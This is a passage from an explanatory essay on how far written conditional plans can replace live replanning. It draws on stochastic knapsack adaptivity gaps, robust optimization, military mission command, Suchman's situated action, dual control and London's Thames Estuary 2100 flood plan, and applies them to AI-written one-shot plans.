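Real branches are less reliable than those in the example. If each repairs only 80% of the failures it is meant for, three branches raise the success rate of the first project to 90% rather than 97%. Problems can also occur together. Suppose two independent problems each have a 20% chance of ruining a project. A fixed plan succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), a branch for one problem raises this to 80%, and a branch for the other raises it to 100%. The second branch adds more than the first because repairing one problem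 does not help if the other still ruins the project. A plan for a long chain of steps may therefore do badly until it covers nearly all the common problems.

### How much a plan loses by not adapting fully

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák used a measure called the adaptivity gap to study how much worse a fixed plan can be than the best adaptive policy. They introduced it for the stochastic knapsack problem, in which someone packs items whose values are known but whose sizes are random and become clear only during packing. The adaptivity gap is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best fixed plan's expected value.

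Suppose a truck has room for 10 cubic metres. Crate A is worth 10 points and takes up either 2 or 6 cubic metres, with equal probability. Crate B is worth 10 points and takes up 8 cubic metres, and crate C is worth 5 points and takes up 4. Loading stops at the first crate that doesn't fit. The best fixed order is worth 15 points on average. A conditional plan that loads A first, then B if A takes up 2 cubic metres or C if A takes up 6, is worth 17.5 points on average, about 1.17 times as much.

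Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, review what is known about the worst case and add new results. If the only loss from an item that doesn't fit is its own value, as in the truck example, Dean and colleagues showed that the gap is at most 4, so the best fixed order achieves at least a quarter of the best policy's value, however many items there are. Barak and Talgam-Cohen found cases where the gap is about 1.37, so no guarantee can exceed about 73%.

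The gap can be larger if one item that doesn't fit means losing everything packed so far. Barak and Talgam-Cohen compare this to a drone that loses all its samples if its battery runs out. They proved that the largest possible gap in this version is between 2 and 8.47, so in the worst case a fixed plan achieves between 12% and 50% of what is possible.

They also asked how much a few observations help in the drone version. One look at how much room is left can raise the expected value by up to 69% compared with the best fixed plan, but never by more. If every item is small on average compared with the space available, they can guarantee that a plan with *k* looks comes within roughly this factor of the best policy:

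2 × ((k + 2) / (k + 1))^(k + 2)

The factor is 8 with no looks, 6.75 with one, about 6.3 with two and about 6.1 with three, and it approaches 5.4 as *k* grows. Most of the improvement comes from the first few looks, and the factor doesn't depend on the number of items. These figures are only what Barak and Talgam-Cohen can guarantee, so actual plans may do much better.

These results modestly support written plans. They hold for arbitrarily large problems, and a policy that uses only a few observations may need far less memory than one that uses them all. But a plan that achieves an eighth or even a quarter of what is possible would count as a failure in most projects. The results also assume that the planner knows every item's value and the probability of every size, and that the sizes are independent, so they don't cover a planner who has left something out.

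For some tasks, the gap between a fixed plan and one that adapts has no limit. If a guard announces the ten-digit code to a safe only on the day, a fixed plan has one chance in ten billion of opening it, while the rule "listen for the code and enter it" always works. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, describes the knapsack result and one by Bertsimas and Goyal, in which a fixed plan comes within a factor of two of full adaptation if the uncertainty is symmetric. It still concludes that adaptive approaches should usually do much better when a problem has many stages.

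Robust optimization, the survey's field, often doesn't use probabilities. The planner knows only the range of what might happen and judges a plan by its worst case. The planner must make some decisions at the start but can leave the rest until the facts are known. Researchers have simplified these later decisions in two main ways. Ben-Tal and co-authors studied affine decision rules, in which each later action is a fixed amount plus a multiple of each measurement. Bertsimas and Caramanis let the responses take any form but limited the plan to *k* of them, which they called finite adaptability.

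Both can be compared in a small example. A shelter with 50 beds may have to take in anywhere from 0 to 100 people. It can rent more beds once it knows how many people are coming, and it must never run short. If every number of people is equally likely, the average number of beds it rents is as follows:

| Rule | Average number of beds rented |
|---|---:|
| Always rent 50 | 50 |
| Rent half as many beds as there are people (the best affine rule) | 25 |
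| Two branches: rent 0 or 50 | 25 |
| Three branches: rent 0, 25 or 50 | 19 |
| Eleven branches: rent 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 50 | 14 |
| Rent exactly as many beds as are missing | 13 |

A rule with three branches removes most of the waste, and one with eleven removes nearly all of it. The last rule is the shortest and does better than any of the others. All six rules call for 50 beds if 100 people come, so a planner who looked only at that worst case would rate them equally and see no benefit from adapting.

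Bertsimas and Caramanis stated that, if a continuity condition holds, a plan with enough branches can get arbitrarily close to the worst-case result of full adaptation. Kedad-Sidhoum, Medvedev and Meunier (2023), in *Finite adaptability in two-stage robust optimization*, found that this condition isn't sufficient. In one counterexample, full adaptation brings the worst-case result down to 0, but any finite number of branches leaves it at 2. In another, the only workable response is to set a quantity exactly equal to a measurement that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A one-line decision rule can do this, but no finite list of responses can. The number of branches a plan would need is therefore a poor guide to how long the plan has to be.

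Kedad-Sidhoum and colleagues proved that the claim does hold under a stricter condition. Some initial decision must leave a nearly optimal response to every circumstance, and each of these responses must also work in all sufficiently similar circumstances. A finite number of responses is then enough, though that number may be enormous. A plan that has to divide each of ten uncertain quantities into ten intervals needs up to ten billion branches.

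Finding the best few branches can also be hard. Bertsimas and Caramanis showed that the problem is NP-hard even with two responses, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Kedad-Sidhoum and colleagues found efficient methods for two or three responses in a restricted class of problems where the range of possible circumstances has a simple shape. They also noted that in this class, full adaptation can be easier to compute than the best small set of responses.

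### Could a book of instructions beat a chess expert?

The comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* include a long argument about how far written rules can go. Soares had used chess as an example of a task too chaotic for a plan written at the start. Richard Korzekwa, a commenter who said he knows little about chess, wasn't sure. He thought a good coach could write instructions that would beat him at least once. He also wouldn't be surprised if readable instructions of a reasonable length could give him a better-than-even chance of beating a particular expert once, by exploiting unnoticed regularities in that expert's play.

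A casual player replied that chess depends on calculating possible moves and replies, and on judging whether the resulting positions are good. People calculate slowly, so they rely on judgement built up through practice. The player doubted that anyone could write this judgement down in a form that a beginner could apply quickly enough, since following the instructions might take hours for each move.

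Another commenter pointed out that chess has rules that cover huge numbers of positions, such as capturing towards the centre and not advancing the pawns in front of the king. This commenter didn't think a list written in a day would let a beginner beat even a modest club player in a 30-minute game. But the best possible book might introduce a hundred new concepts as useful as "pressure" or "development". A reader who had absorbed them might see at a glance that a move was bad, without calculating why.

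The sceptics answered that principles often conflict, and that it takes practice to know which one matters more. They added that a beginner can't capture towards the centre without noticing that a capture is possible. One of them said that players often get worse after reading a chess book, until they have absorbed its advice. The commenter who had proposed the new concepts replied that existing books don't show how good a book could be, because people have put far more effort into playing chess well than into explaining it. One sceptic had argued that the reader's ability to learn would limit the benefit of even a perfect book, but dropped this objection after hearing about research on machine teaching, which looks for the examples that help a learner learn fastest.

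They also considered a book of memorized moves. One commenter assumed that a beginner could remember 1,000 of them. A book that covers the two most likely replies to each move would then last about ten moves, while a typical game lasts about 30. If the expert plays one of those two replies 90% of the time, the game has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of still being in the book at the tenth move. An opponent, unlike the weather, can also look for gaps in a plan, so an expert who suspects the beginner is playing from memory can choose an unusual move and leave the book at once.

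Nobody in the discussion tested any of this, so it doesn't settle how good a chess book could be. But it does show that counting a plan's branches leaves out the work of applying its rules. A rule can replace a live reasoner only if whoever follows it doesn't have to redo the planner's work. "Play the move that leads to a forced win" is a short rule, but it is useless to a beginner because following it takes all the calculation that the plan was supposed to replace. "Order enough to bring the stock up to 40 boxes" is just as short, and anyone who can subtract can follow it.

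Soares's doubt was more about pivotal acts than about chess. He still didn't know of any that seemed to need only shallow reactions during execution, but he encouraged people to keep looking for one and to describe it in concrete detail.

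## The case that the people carrying out the plan can do the replanning

One of Soares's four outcomes is a plan that works only if a live reasoner deals with whatever comes up. He treats this as a failure, because people would then have to make sure that the reasoner pursues what they want. But the people who carry out a plan are live reasoners, and most plans have always relied on them. An architect's drawings don't include instructions for hitting rock during digging, because builders know how to handle that. On this third view, an AI could write down the aim, the main line of action, the priorities and the limits, and the people carrying out the plan would work out the rest as they went.

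Someone who holds this view can accept most of Soares's argument, including his claim that no list of branches could cover a hard project. The disagreement is about whether the reasoner the plan lacks has to be a machine. *dxu's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, describes a reasoner as a way to get from a compact description of an outcome to a method of choosing actions that lead there. "Get the convoy across the river by nightfall" is such a description, and it works as an instruction because a driver can work out which actions will achieve it.

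If people do the replanning, nobody has to design a new mind and then find out what it wants. But the replanning is then limited by human reasoning ability, so the approach suits projects that need exceptional ability only at the start and ordinary competence afterwards. If an AI gives chemists the structure of a new drug, they can cope with a late delivery or a contaminated batch on their own. Soares's biologist is a harder case, because a surprising result may force the biologist to rethink the whole project. Human scientists do manage this, but from then on the project moves only as fast as they can think, and the AI's plan has helped only with the part before the surprise.

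### Orders that leave the method open

Armies have the longest experience with plans of this kind. In mission command, a commander gives subordinates an aim and lets them decide how to reach it. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the method to reforms in Prussia after Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena. The reformers realized that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke’s Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, credits Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff from 1857 to 1888, with being the first military leader to see that one central commander could no longer direct an army's formations.

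In a passage that the U.S. Army reproduces, Moltke argued that nobody can rely on a plan past the first clash with the enemy's main army, because each major encounter creates a new situation that the next decisions have to start from. He made an exception for the opening stage, when an army mobilizes and gathers its forces, because a staff can calculate that in advance. He also thought that commanders who keep intervening do harm by taking over work that others should be doing and by giving themselves more tasks than they can finish.

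An American regulation of 1905, which the U.S. Army quotes as an early statement of the same idea, told officers to avoid detailed instructions if an order would take a long time to arrive, or if its writer couldn't fully foresee the circumstances in which people would carry it out. Anyone writing a one-shot plan is always in this position. The regulation said that such an order should stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed".

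In current American practice, the most important part of an order is the commander's intent. This is a short statement that should allow subordinates to achieve the result without further orders, even if the operation doesn't go as planned. It usually has three parts:

1. The purpose, which explains why the operation matters to the larger campaign.
2. The key tasks, which are the few things the force as a whole must do, such as holding a particular piece of ground.
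3. The end state, which describes how things should stand when the operation is over.

The Army thinks a commander's intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. If the original plan stops making sense, they use the key tasks in the intent to decide what to do instead. Commanders also give the purpose of each key task, so a unit that can't do the task as described can look for another way to get the same effect.

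Ulysses Grant's orders to William Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War, show how little an order can specify about method. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together. He asked Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, get as far as he could into enemy territory and damage the enemy's war resources, but wrote that he didn't propose to lay down a plan of campaign. Sherman replied six days later with his own plan, and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. He understood how his campaign was supposed to help the others, so he could serve that purpose whatever route he took.

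An order can give even less detail. Rosseels quotes Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of a German armoured force, who told his commanders in May 1940 to get their divisions across the river Meuse and left the method up to them.

The same principle applies to small units. The Tactical Notebook's *Initiative and Obedience* (2026) introduces a new translation of "The Art of Command", a 1907 article by Clemens Spohn, who had fought in France. In one of Spohn's exercises, the enemy tries to get around the left side of a defending battalion. The battalion commander tells the captain of the reserve company to repel the flank attack but doesn't say how. If the ground is favourable, the captain can launch a sudden counterattack. Otherwise the company can take up a position to the side of the main line and slightly behind it, which forces the enemy either to go further around or to give up. The commander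 could have written both options into the plan as branches, but the captain would still have had to judge the ground.

Mission command still uses branches. *Joint Planning* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017 edition) treats contingency plans as "branches and sequels" to campaign plans. A branch here is an alternative that planners prepare in case circumstances change during an operation. A sequel is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends, so planners might prepare one for victory and another for a stalemate. In planning research, both would be parts of a conditional plan, with the condition for a branch tested during the operation and the condition for a sequel tested at its end.

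The U.S. Army wants senior commanders to spend their time on branches and sequels and leave the details of current operations to subordinates. A one-shot plan could divide the work similarly, with a few written branches for the major decision points and human judgement for everything smaller. Even the written part has limited authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, a web page about joint doctrine manuals, describes that doctrine as official advice but calls the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations".

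### What mission command demands of subordinates

A two-sentence order can depend on years of training that it doesn't mention. The Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the requirements of mission command. Soldiers build competence through repeated, realistic training. Trust grows out of shared experience, and subordinates are more willing to act on their own if they expect their commander to stand by the outcome. Shared understanding comes partly from a common education and professional language, and it fades if people don't keep talking to each other. If an AI gave the same two-sentence order to people without that training, they would have much less to work with.

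The order is also part of a conversation. Grant asked Sherman to send him a plan of operations as early as possible, and could have corrected any misunderstanding before the campaign began. The Army advises commanders to deliver their intent in person when possible, so that subordinates can ask questions. Commanders also keep some decisions for themselves, and they continue to receive reports and issue new orders. After a single planning call, the executors have only the document. They can discuss it with each other and rehearse it, but asking the planner what a sentence means would take a second call, so a one-shot plan has to answer their questions in advance.

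Armies do not leave the method open in every operation, either. The Army advises tighter control when many units must act together quickly, such as when they break through an obstacle or cross a river under threat. In an air assault, the flight and landing require exact timing, while the plan for fighting on the ground needs less detail. A pursuit leaves much more room for initiative. Other reasons for tighter control include high risk, legal or ethical uncertainty, and a unit's lack of training.

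After the victory over France in 1871, German officers disagreed about how much freedom to give junior leaders. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, named after the German term for mission command, describes one group that wanted to specify actions in battle in full detail. These officers thought detailed orders would counteract the scattering of troops under enemy fire and restrain junior leaders who were acting too independently. Their opponents, led by Lieutenant General von Schlichting, wanted small units to act on their own. Both sides had a point, because someone who adapts the plan well in one place can spoil it for someone else who was counting on the original.

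This history is weaker evidence than it may look. A manual describes how an army wants its officers to behave, but Rosseels asks why commanders who value mission command don't always use it. Prussia won its wars against Austria and France with mission command, but its railways and efficient mobilization also helped. The military record does show that large organizations have long relied on this kind of plan in settings where a commander who tried to foresee everything would have failed.

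### Plans as resources for people who improvise

Some researchers argue that people use nearly all plans in this way, whether or not the plan's author intends it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the best-known version of this argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She gives the example of canoeists who study a stretch of rapids from above and decide to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move hard to the right. Once they are in the current, they respond to the water with whatever skill they have. The plan is useful because it puts them in a good position to use that skill, even though it leaves out nearly everything they do.

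Suchman's main evidence came from people using a photocopier at Xerox, where she worked. The machine had a help system whose designers had written a plan for each kind of copying job, and it displayed instructions according to where the user seemed to be in the plan. Suchman recorded pairs of first-time users on video. The machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. When users misunderstood an instruction but happened to do something that fitted the plan, the machine continued as if they had understood. The plan couldn't determine what each instruction meant on that particular machine, so the users had to work it out themselves.

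*What Are Plans For?* (1990), by Philip Agre and David Chapman, applies similar ideas to AI. It contrasts two views of plans. On the first, a plan is like a computer program, and using it means executing each instruction. On the second, a plan is a form of communication, like directions a friend gives a visitor. "Go to the end of the street and turn left up the hill" works only if the visitor can decide what counts as the end of the street. Using the directions takes intelligence, but the visitor would have a much harder time finding the place without them.

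If this is right, Soares's contrast between a finished plan and a live reasoner is too sharp for plans that people carry out. Every instruction, even one as plain as "tighten the bolt", takes some reasoning to follow, and the plan's writer has to decide how much to leave to the reader.

Planning researchers replied that the contrast between planning and improvising was exaggerated. In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, argued that a plan in their field can be a strategy for choosing each action using the information the person or program currently has about the situation, rather than a fixed list of actions. Such a strategy is much like the conditional plans and policies of planning theory.

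People also follow written procedures closely in some kinds of work. Kjeld Schmidt, who studied how people coordinate work, pointed this out in *Of Maps and Scripts* (1997). He agreed that some plans are like maps, which people consult while finding their own way, but thought others are more like scripts. One of his examples is the kanban system, in which cards travel around a factory with containers of parts. When a card comes back to a workstation, the workers there make another batch. They don't have to work out the production schedule themselves, and they depart from the cards only when something unusual happens.

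Scripts work in a factory partly because people have arranged the factory to suit scripts. The parts are standardized, each container holds a known number of them, and someone has removed most of what could go wrong. A planner who wants people to follow a script can begin with steps that make the surroundings more predictable. Where that isn't possible, as in rapids or a battle, the skill of the people carrying out the plan matters more.

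### One instruction in three forms

A small example shows what changes when a planner leaves more to the executor. A clinic wants a nurse to vaccinate children in a mountain village. The planner could write the instruction in any of these forms:

1. Steps only: "Take 60 doses to the village school. Vaccinate children there from nine until noon. Bring unused doses back to the clinic."
2. Steps with branches: "Take 60 doses to the village school. If the main road is closed, use the river track. Vaccinate children there from nine until noon. If fewer than 20 have come by noon, stay until two. If the cool box goes above 8 degrees, throw the doses away. Bring unused doses back to the clinic."
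3. Purpose with limits: "Measles has reached the next valley. Vaccinate as many of the village's children as you can today, starting with the under-fives. We expect to find them at the school between nine and noon. Don't use doses that have been above 8 degrees or vaccinate a child without a parent's consent, and be back by dark."

The nurse arrives to find the school locked. A neighbour says there is a funeral and nearly every family is at a farm three kilometres away.

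| Form | What the nurse does | What the nurse must know |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | Waits until noon and brings back 60 doses | How to give the vaccine and find the school |
| Steps with branches | Waits until two and brings back 60 doses | Also how to carry out each test, such as reading the thermometer |
| Purpose with limits | Drives to the farm and asks the families when they would like the children vaccinated | Also that a barn will do as well as a school, how long the cool box stays cold, and how to approach people at a funeral |

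The second version does have a branch that applies, since fewer than 20 children have come by noon. But the planner wrote that branch for families who were running late, and waiting doesn't help when everyone is somewhere else. A nurse with common sense might ignore either of the first two versions and go to the farm anyway. That would be replanning, and the nurse would have to guess what the clinic wanted.

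The third version is about as long as the second and works in many more unexpected situations, but only because the nurse knows so much. A driver with no medical training could carry out the first version up to the vaccinations, and could do little more than that with the third.

Leaving the method open can also do damage. Suppose the planner needs about 20 unused doses for babies in another village the next day. A nurse who follows the first version brings them back without needing to know why. Under the third version, the nurse may give them to teenagers, which serves the stated purpose but leaves the babies without vaccine. One more sentence in the instruction, saying what the leftover doses are for, would prevent this. When the people carrying out a plan can change its steps, the plan has to explain needs that fixed steps would have met without explanation.

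### When people can't repair the plan

The main objection is that if the plan goes wrong at a point people don't understand, they may be no more able to repair it than they were to write it. They would ask an AI for a plan because they couldn't make one as good themselves. To replace a failed step, they have to know what it was for, find something else that does the same job, and check that the substitute doesn't upset the rest of the plan.

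How serious this is depends on whether people can follow the plan's logic once someone explains it. Many ideas are hard to discover but easy to understand. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have boiled maize with lime or ash for thousands of years. When maize spread to Europe, people generally left this step out, and many of the poor who ate little else developed pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of the vitamin niacin. Lime makes the niacin in maize available to the body. Scientists didn't work out the cause of pellagra until the twentieth century, but a cook can understand the explanation in a minute. A cook who understands why lime is used can serve other foods that contain niacin when there is no lime. People could adapt an AI-written plan that depends on an unfamiliar fact in the same way, provided that the plan includes the fact.

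Even so, people may understand a plan and still be unable to repair it. Suppose a warehouse has 40 crates of different weights, and a computer finds a set that weighs exactly 1,000 kilograms. Anyone can check the answer by adding up the weights. But if one of the chosen crates is damaged, there are 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations of the other 39, and the workers may be unable to find one with the right weight. If the load can be 20 kilograms over or under, they can probably swap in a crate of similar weight. This kind of slack makes a plan easier to repair, but a plan that gets the most out of every resource may have none.

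With other plans, an explanation may not help at all. In the argument about chess books on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the casual player said that the computer moves people find baffling depend on deep searches, which nobody can do in their head during a game. The computer may have chosen such a move because it came out best among millions of continuations. A beginner can memorize the move but won't know how to continue if the opponent does something unexpected.

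Even a successful line of chess moves may end before the game is over. A commenter who looked for lines to use against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen had to assume that he would resign once his position was lost. If Carlsen played on, a beginner who had run out of instructions would have to win alone, and might not understand why the position was winning.

If the people carrying out such a plan can't repair it, they can stop, return to something they understand, or ask the planner again. Asking again brings back the repeated consultation that Soares warned about, unless surprises are rare. Experiments with people who follow AI-written plans can show how often they make good repairs, but whether the ability to make repairs gives people control over the outcome is a separate question.

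The people who request a plan can reduce the problem by asking for one they could repair, even if it works less often when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a baffling plan succeeds 90% of the time without surprises and always fails if there is a surprise. A plainer plan succeeds 75% of the time without surprises, and people can repair it after four surprises out of five, which restores its 75% chance of success. If the chance of a surprise is 50%, the baffling plan succeeds 45% of the time and the plainer one 67.5%. The baffling plan is better only if that chance is below 20%.

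## Events the planner did not foresee

Some surprises are much harder to plan for than others. Suppose that in 1890 someone writes instructions for a geological expedition that will carry glass photographic plates, which stray light can ruin. Three things might go wrong:

1. A mule carrying a crate of plates falls into a river. The planner knows that this happens but has no idea how often it happens on this route.
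2. A customs officer opens a box of plates in daylight. Anyone who had taken plates across a border could have warned of this, but the planner didn't think of it.
3. Uranium ore among the rock samples fogs the plates through their wrapping. Nobody could have listed this in 1890, because Henri Becquerel didn't discover the rays responsible until 1896.

An event with unknown odds is the easiest of these to handle. The planner can write "if you lose a crate, photograph only the most important sites" without knowing how likely the loss is. The odds matter only if a precaution costs something in advance. A £10 waterproof crate that would save plates worth £200 is worth buying if the chance of a fall is above 5%. A planner who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 20% can't use this calculation to decide, but can still choose to guard against the worst case.

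More thought or a second reader might catch an omission like the customs officer. A more capable planner should leave out less, although it may lack local facts that nobody included in the request. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, that can be used to estimate how much a list leaves out. If earlier expeditions reported 40 mishaps, and six of those were each the only one of its kind, then roughly 6/40, or 15%, of future mishaps will be of kinds that nobody has recorded. The estimate assumes that future expeditions resemble past ones.

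More thought helps with the uranium only if the planner can work out the missing concept. An AI might anticipate some discoveries from evidence that people have but haven't understood, but it couldn't reliably anticipate one that depends on the result of an experiment nobody has done.

### Coverage is different from prediction

A plan can deal with an event that the planner didn't predict. Suppose a test has ten equally likely results and the plan has a suitable instruction for each. The planner's best guess will be right only 10% of the time, but the plan covers all ten results. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't make a conditional plan fail, so Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos counts mainly against plans that depend on long forecasts.

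A branch can even cover an event that its writer couldn't have described. Suppose the expedition's instructions include "develop one plate from each box every week, and if it shows fog, switch to a box stored somewhere else". This works if the customs officer fogged the plates, and may work if the uranium did, because developing a plate shows the fog whatever caused it. The planner has to know about fogged plates but not about radioactivity. However, the geologists won't know what fogged the plates, so they may put the ore next to the good box.

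A contingency triggered by an effect can fail when different causes of that effect need different responses. A person with diabetes who collapses may need sugar or insulin, and giving insulin to someone who needs sugar can be fatal. The instruction "If the patient collapses, give insulin" applies to both cases but covers only one, because an instruction covers a case only if it suits that case.

Prediction still matters when a response takes a long time to prepare. The expedition can switch boxes in a minute, but a city that needs 20 years to build a sea wall has to start 20 years before the water arrives. It can't wait to see which branch of its plan applies.

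### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and works out what each available act would lead to in each state. The best act is the one with the highest expected utility.

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three acts, there are only six outcomes to compare. Using the saucer protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. The saucer option is a simple conditional plan, since the cook adds the egg to the bowl only if it is good.

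Savage summed up this approach as "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing a policy today for every situation that might arise in the rest of one's life. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), by his son Sam Savage, quotes him as saying that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

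Savage therefore confined his theory to what he called small worlds. He called using it elsewhere "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous", according to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if people can always look before they leap, and large if it contains some bridges they cannot cross before they come to them.

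This limit also affects anyone who replans. Even with reports at every step, they still have to choose the next action using some list of possibilities, although an unexpected report can add to the list, as the ferry sign did.

People simplify decisions by ignoring some possibilities. A cook can reasonably ignore the chance of a gas leak during the few minutes it takes to make an omelette. A one-shot plan depends on the possibilities it omits staying unimportant until the work is finished. That assumption is safer for a week of factory work than for 20 years of research.

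### Plans that schedule their own learning

A planner who doesn't know how the world will respond can tell the executor to find out. Suppose a farm will grow wheat for ten seasons. The usual seed yields 4.5 tonnes per hectare. A new seed yields either 6 or 2, with equal probability, and will do the same every season. For a single season the usual seed is better, because the new one averages only 4. Over ten seasons the usual seed yields 45 tonnes per hectare. The plan "try the new seed, and keep it if it yields 6" averages 51.25. Trying it on only a tenth of the land in the first season raises the average to 51.7, because less wheat is lost if the new seed turns out to be worse.

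The planner never has to learn which seed is better. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied problems of this kind in the early 1960s under the name dual control, because each action both affects the system and provides information about how it behaves. It is often best to accept slightly worse immediate performance to get information that will improve later decisions.

In *On Planning while Learning*, Safra and Tennenholtz studied how large such plans have to be. Their planner has a list of ways the environment might behave but doesn't know which is correct. For example, a doctor treating an injured patient knows which injuries are possible but not which one the patient has, and the effect of each treatment depends on the injury. A plan is satisfactory if it reaches the goal whichever behaviour on the list is the real one.

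The order of the steps can determine whether the project succeeds. Suppose one action reaches the goal under the first possible behaviour but leads to a dead end under the second. If the executor tries it at once, the project may fail permanently. If there is a harmless, reversible test that gives visibly different results under the two behaviours, the executor can run it first, undo it and then choose the right action.

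Safra and Tennenholtz proved that if there aren't too many behaviours or observable situations, and any satisfactory plan exists, then a reasonably short one does too. Each behaviour fully determines what every action does, so it leads the executor along a single path through the plan. If the behaviours are 20 possible injuries, a doctor's plan needs at most 20 paths, however many observations the doctor makes. A path never needs to return to the same observable situation unless the doctor has ruled out an injury since the last time, so with 50 observable situations, no path needs more than 1,000 steps.

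If Soares's biologist were choosing between 20 theories, each of which fully determined the results of every experiment, a plan would need only 20 paths rather than billions. It would need more if chance affected the results, because one theory could then lead to many different sequences of results.

A short list of behaviours also makes a plan easier to check, since a computer can run the plan against each one in turn. Finding a plan is harder, and Safra and Tennenholtz concluded that it appears intractable even for simple classes of problems. They suggest that a person propose a plan, have the computer report exactly where it fails, and try again.

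All of this depends on the correct behaviour being on the list. A plan that schedules its own learning can handle unknown odds, but it can't select a theory its writer left out. Sometimes the results fit none of the listed theories, which at least shows that something is missing. But an unlisted injury may produce the same blood pressure and temperature as a listed one, and the doctor will then continue the wrong treatment.

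### What to do when no branch applies

A planner who expects to have missed something can add a catch-all branch, which might tell the executor to stop safely, ask the planner again, or use their own judgement. These responses only work if the executor notices that something unexpected has happened. A careful planner therefore writes down what should happen as well as what to do. For example, adding "it should stay between 60 and 70 degrees" to "heat the mixture for an hour" helps the executor notice a problem.

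To compare the three instructions, suppose a project has 20 stages, each with a 2% chance of an event that the plan doesn't cover, and nothing else can go wrong. An executor who stops at the first such event finishes the project about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The plan is still one-shot, but about a third of projects go unfinished.

Stopping also has to be possible. A train can stop almost anywhere, but an aircraft has to land first, and a surgeon can't walk away halfway through an operation. A planner may have to choose a slower route that always has a safe stopping point nearby, as when an airline keeps a twin-engined aircraft within reach of an airport. Every trip then takes longer, including those on which nothing goes wrong.

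If the executor can ask the planner again and the planner always finds a solution, the project always succeeds. Projects need an average of 0.4 extra planning calls, and two in three need none. But the project as a whole no longer follows a one-shot plan. The executor also has to describe the problem well enough for the planner to solve it. For example, a geologist in 1890 could have reported that the photographic plates were fogged, but might not have thought to mention the rocks.

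Executors who use their own judgement take over the planner's work. If they handle 80% of unexpected events correctly, the project succeeds about 92% of the time (0.996²⁰). That is a much higher success rate than stopping gives, but a bad improvisation may do more damage than an unfinished project. In this example, telling them to stop is better if a failed improvisation does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a completed project does good.

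A plan can combine local discretion, consulting the planner, and shutting down. A laboratory might let its technicians decide how to replace a broken instrument, but require them to call the planner about an unexplained result and to shut everything down if a toxic gas escapes. The planner has to sort unforeseen events by how much harm a mistake would do. This is often easier than naming the events, because one response can cover many causes, as when a gas alarm requires a shutdown whatever set it off.

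### London's flood plan

A city threatened by a rising sea can't stop protecting itself against floods. In London, the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, and about 330 kilometres of walls and embankments protect 1.42 million people from tidal floods. The *TE2100 Plan* (2012), published by the Environment Agency, the public body that leads this work, sets out how to manage flood risk in the Thames Estuary (TE) until the end of the century.

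The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is a well-known example of adaptive policy pathways, in which planners map out several possible sequences of actions, monitor conditions, and change the timing or switch to another sequence if necessary. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the monitoring report for the plan's ten-year review, the Agency can bring forward the deadlines for raising London's defences if projected sea level rise increases and push them back if it decreases. The heights of the defences at each stage stay the same. If projected sea level rise increases a lot, the Agency can consider another pathway.

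The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people at risk. After a public consultation on the draft plan, it added an indicator for other major changes, such as a new development on a possible barrier site or a change in government policy. This catch-all is meant to show when the plan may need another look.

A trigger that uses measured sea level still depends on a forecast when construction takes years. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper on planning for the estuary, shows how the date of a decision depends on an indicator's threshold and the lead time for construction. Suppose London needs higher walls once the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and raising them takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. But if the rate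 then doubles, the water will reach the threshold in ten years, when the work is only half done. To guard against this, the paper requires a review of the plan if the indicators differ significantly from the plan's assumptions.

The most important threshold for London's walls is the number of times the Barrier closes. Its operators shut the gates when they expect a tide to overtop the walls upstream. The Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls would let the operators leave the gates open for more tides. The original plan set a deadline of 2065 for raising them, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives a new deadline of 2050. Together with the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, last updated in December 2025, it shows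 what the review changed:

| Task | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

No measured threshold triggered these changes. By 2020, the number of Thames Barrier closures had shown no statistically significant increase. The Barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but it closed more than ten times in only two other years. A badly written rule that required higher walls after any year with 50 closures would have been triggered by a single exceptional year.

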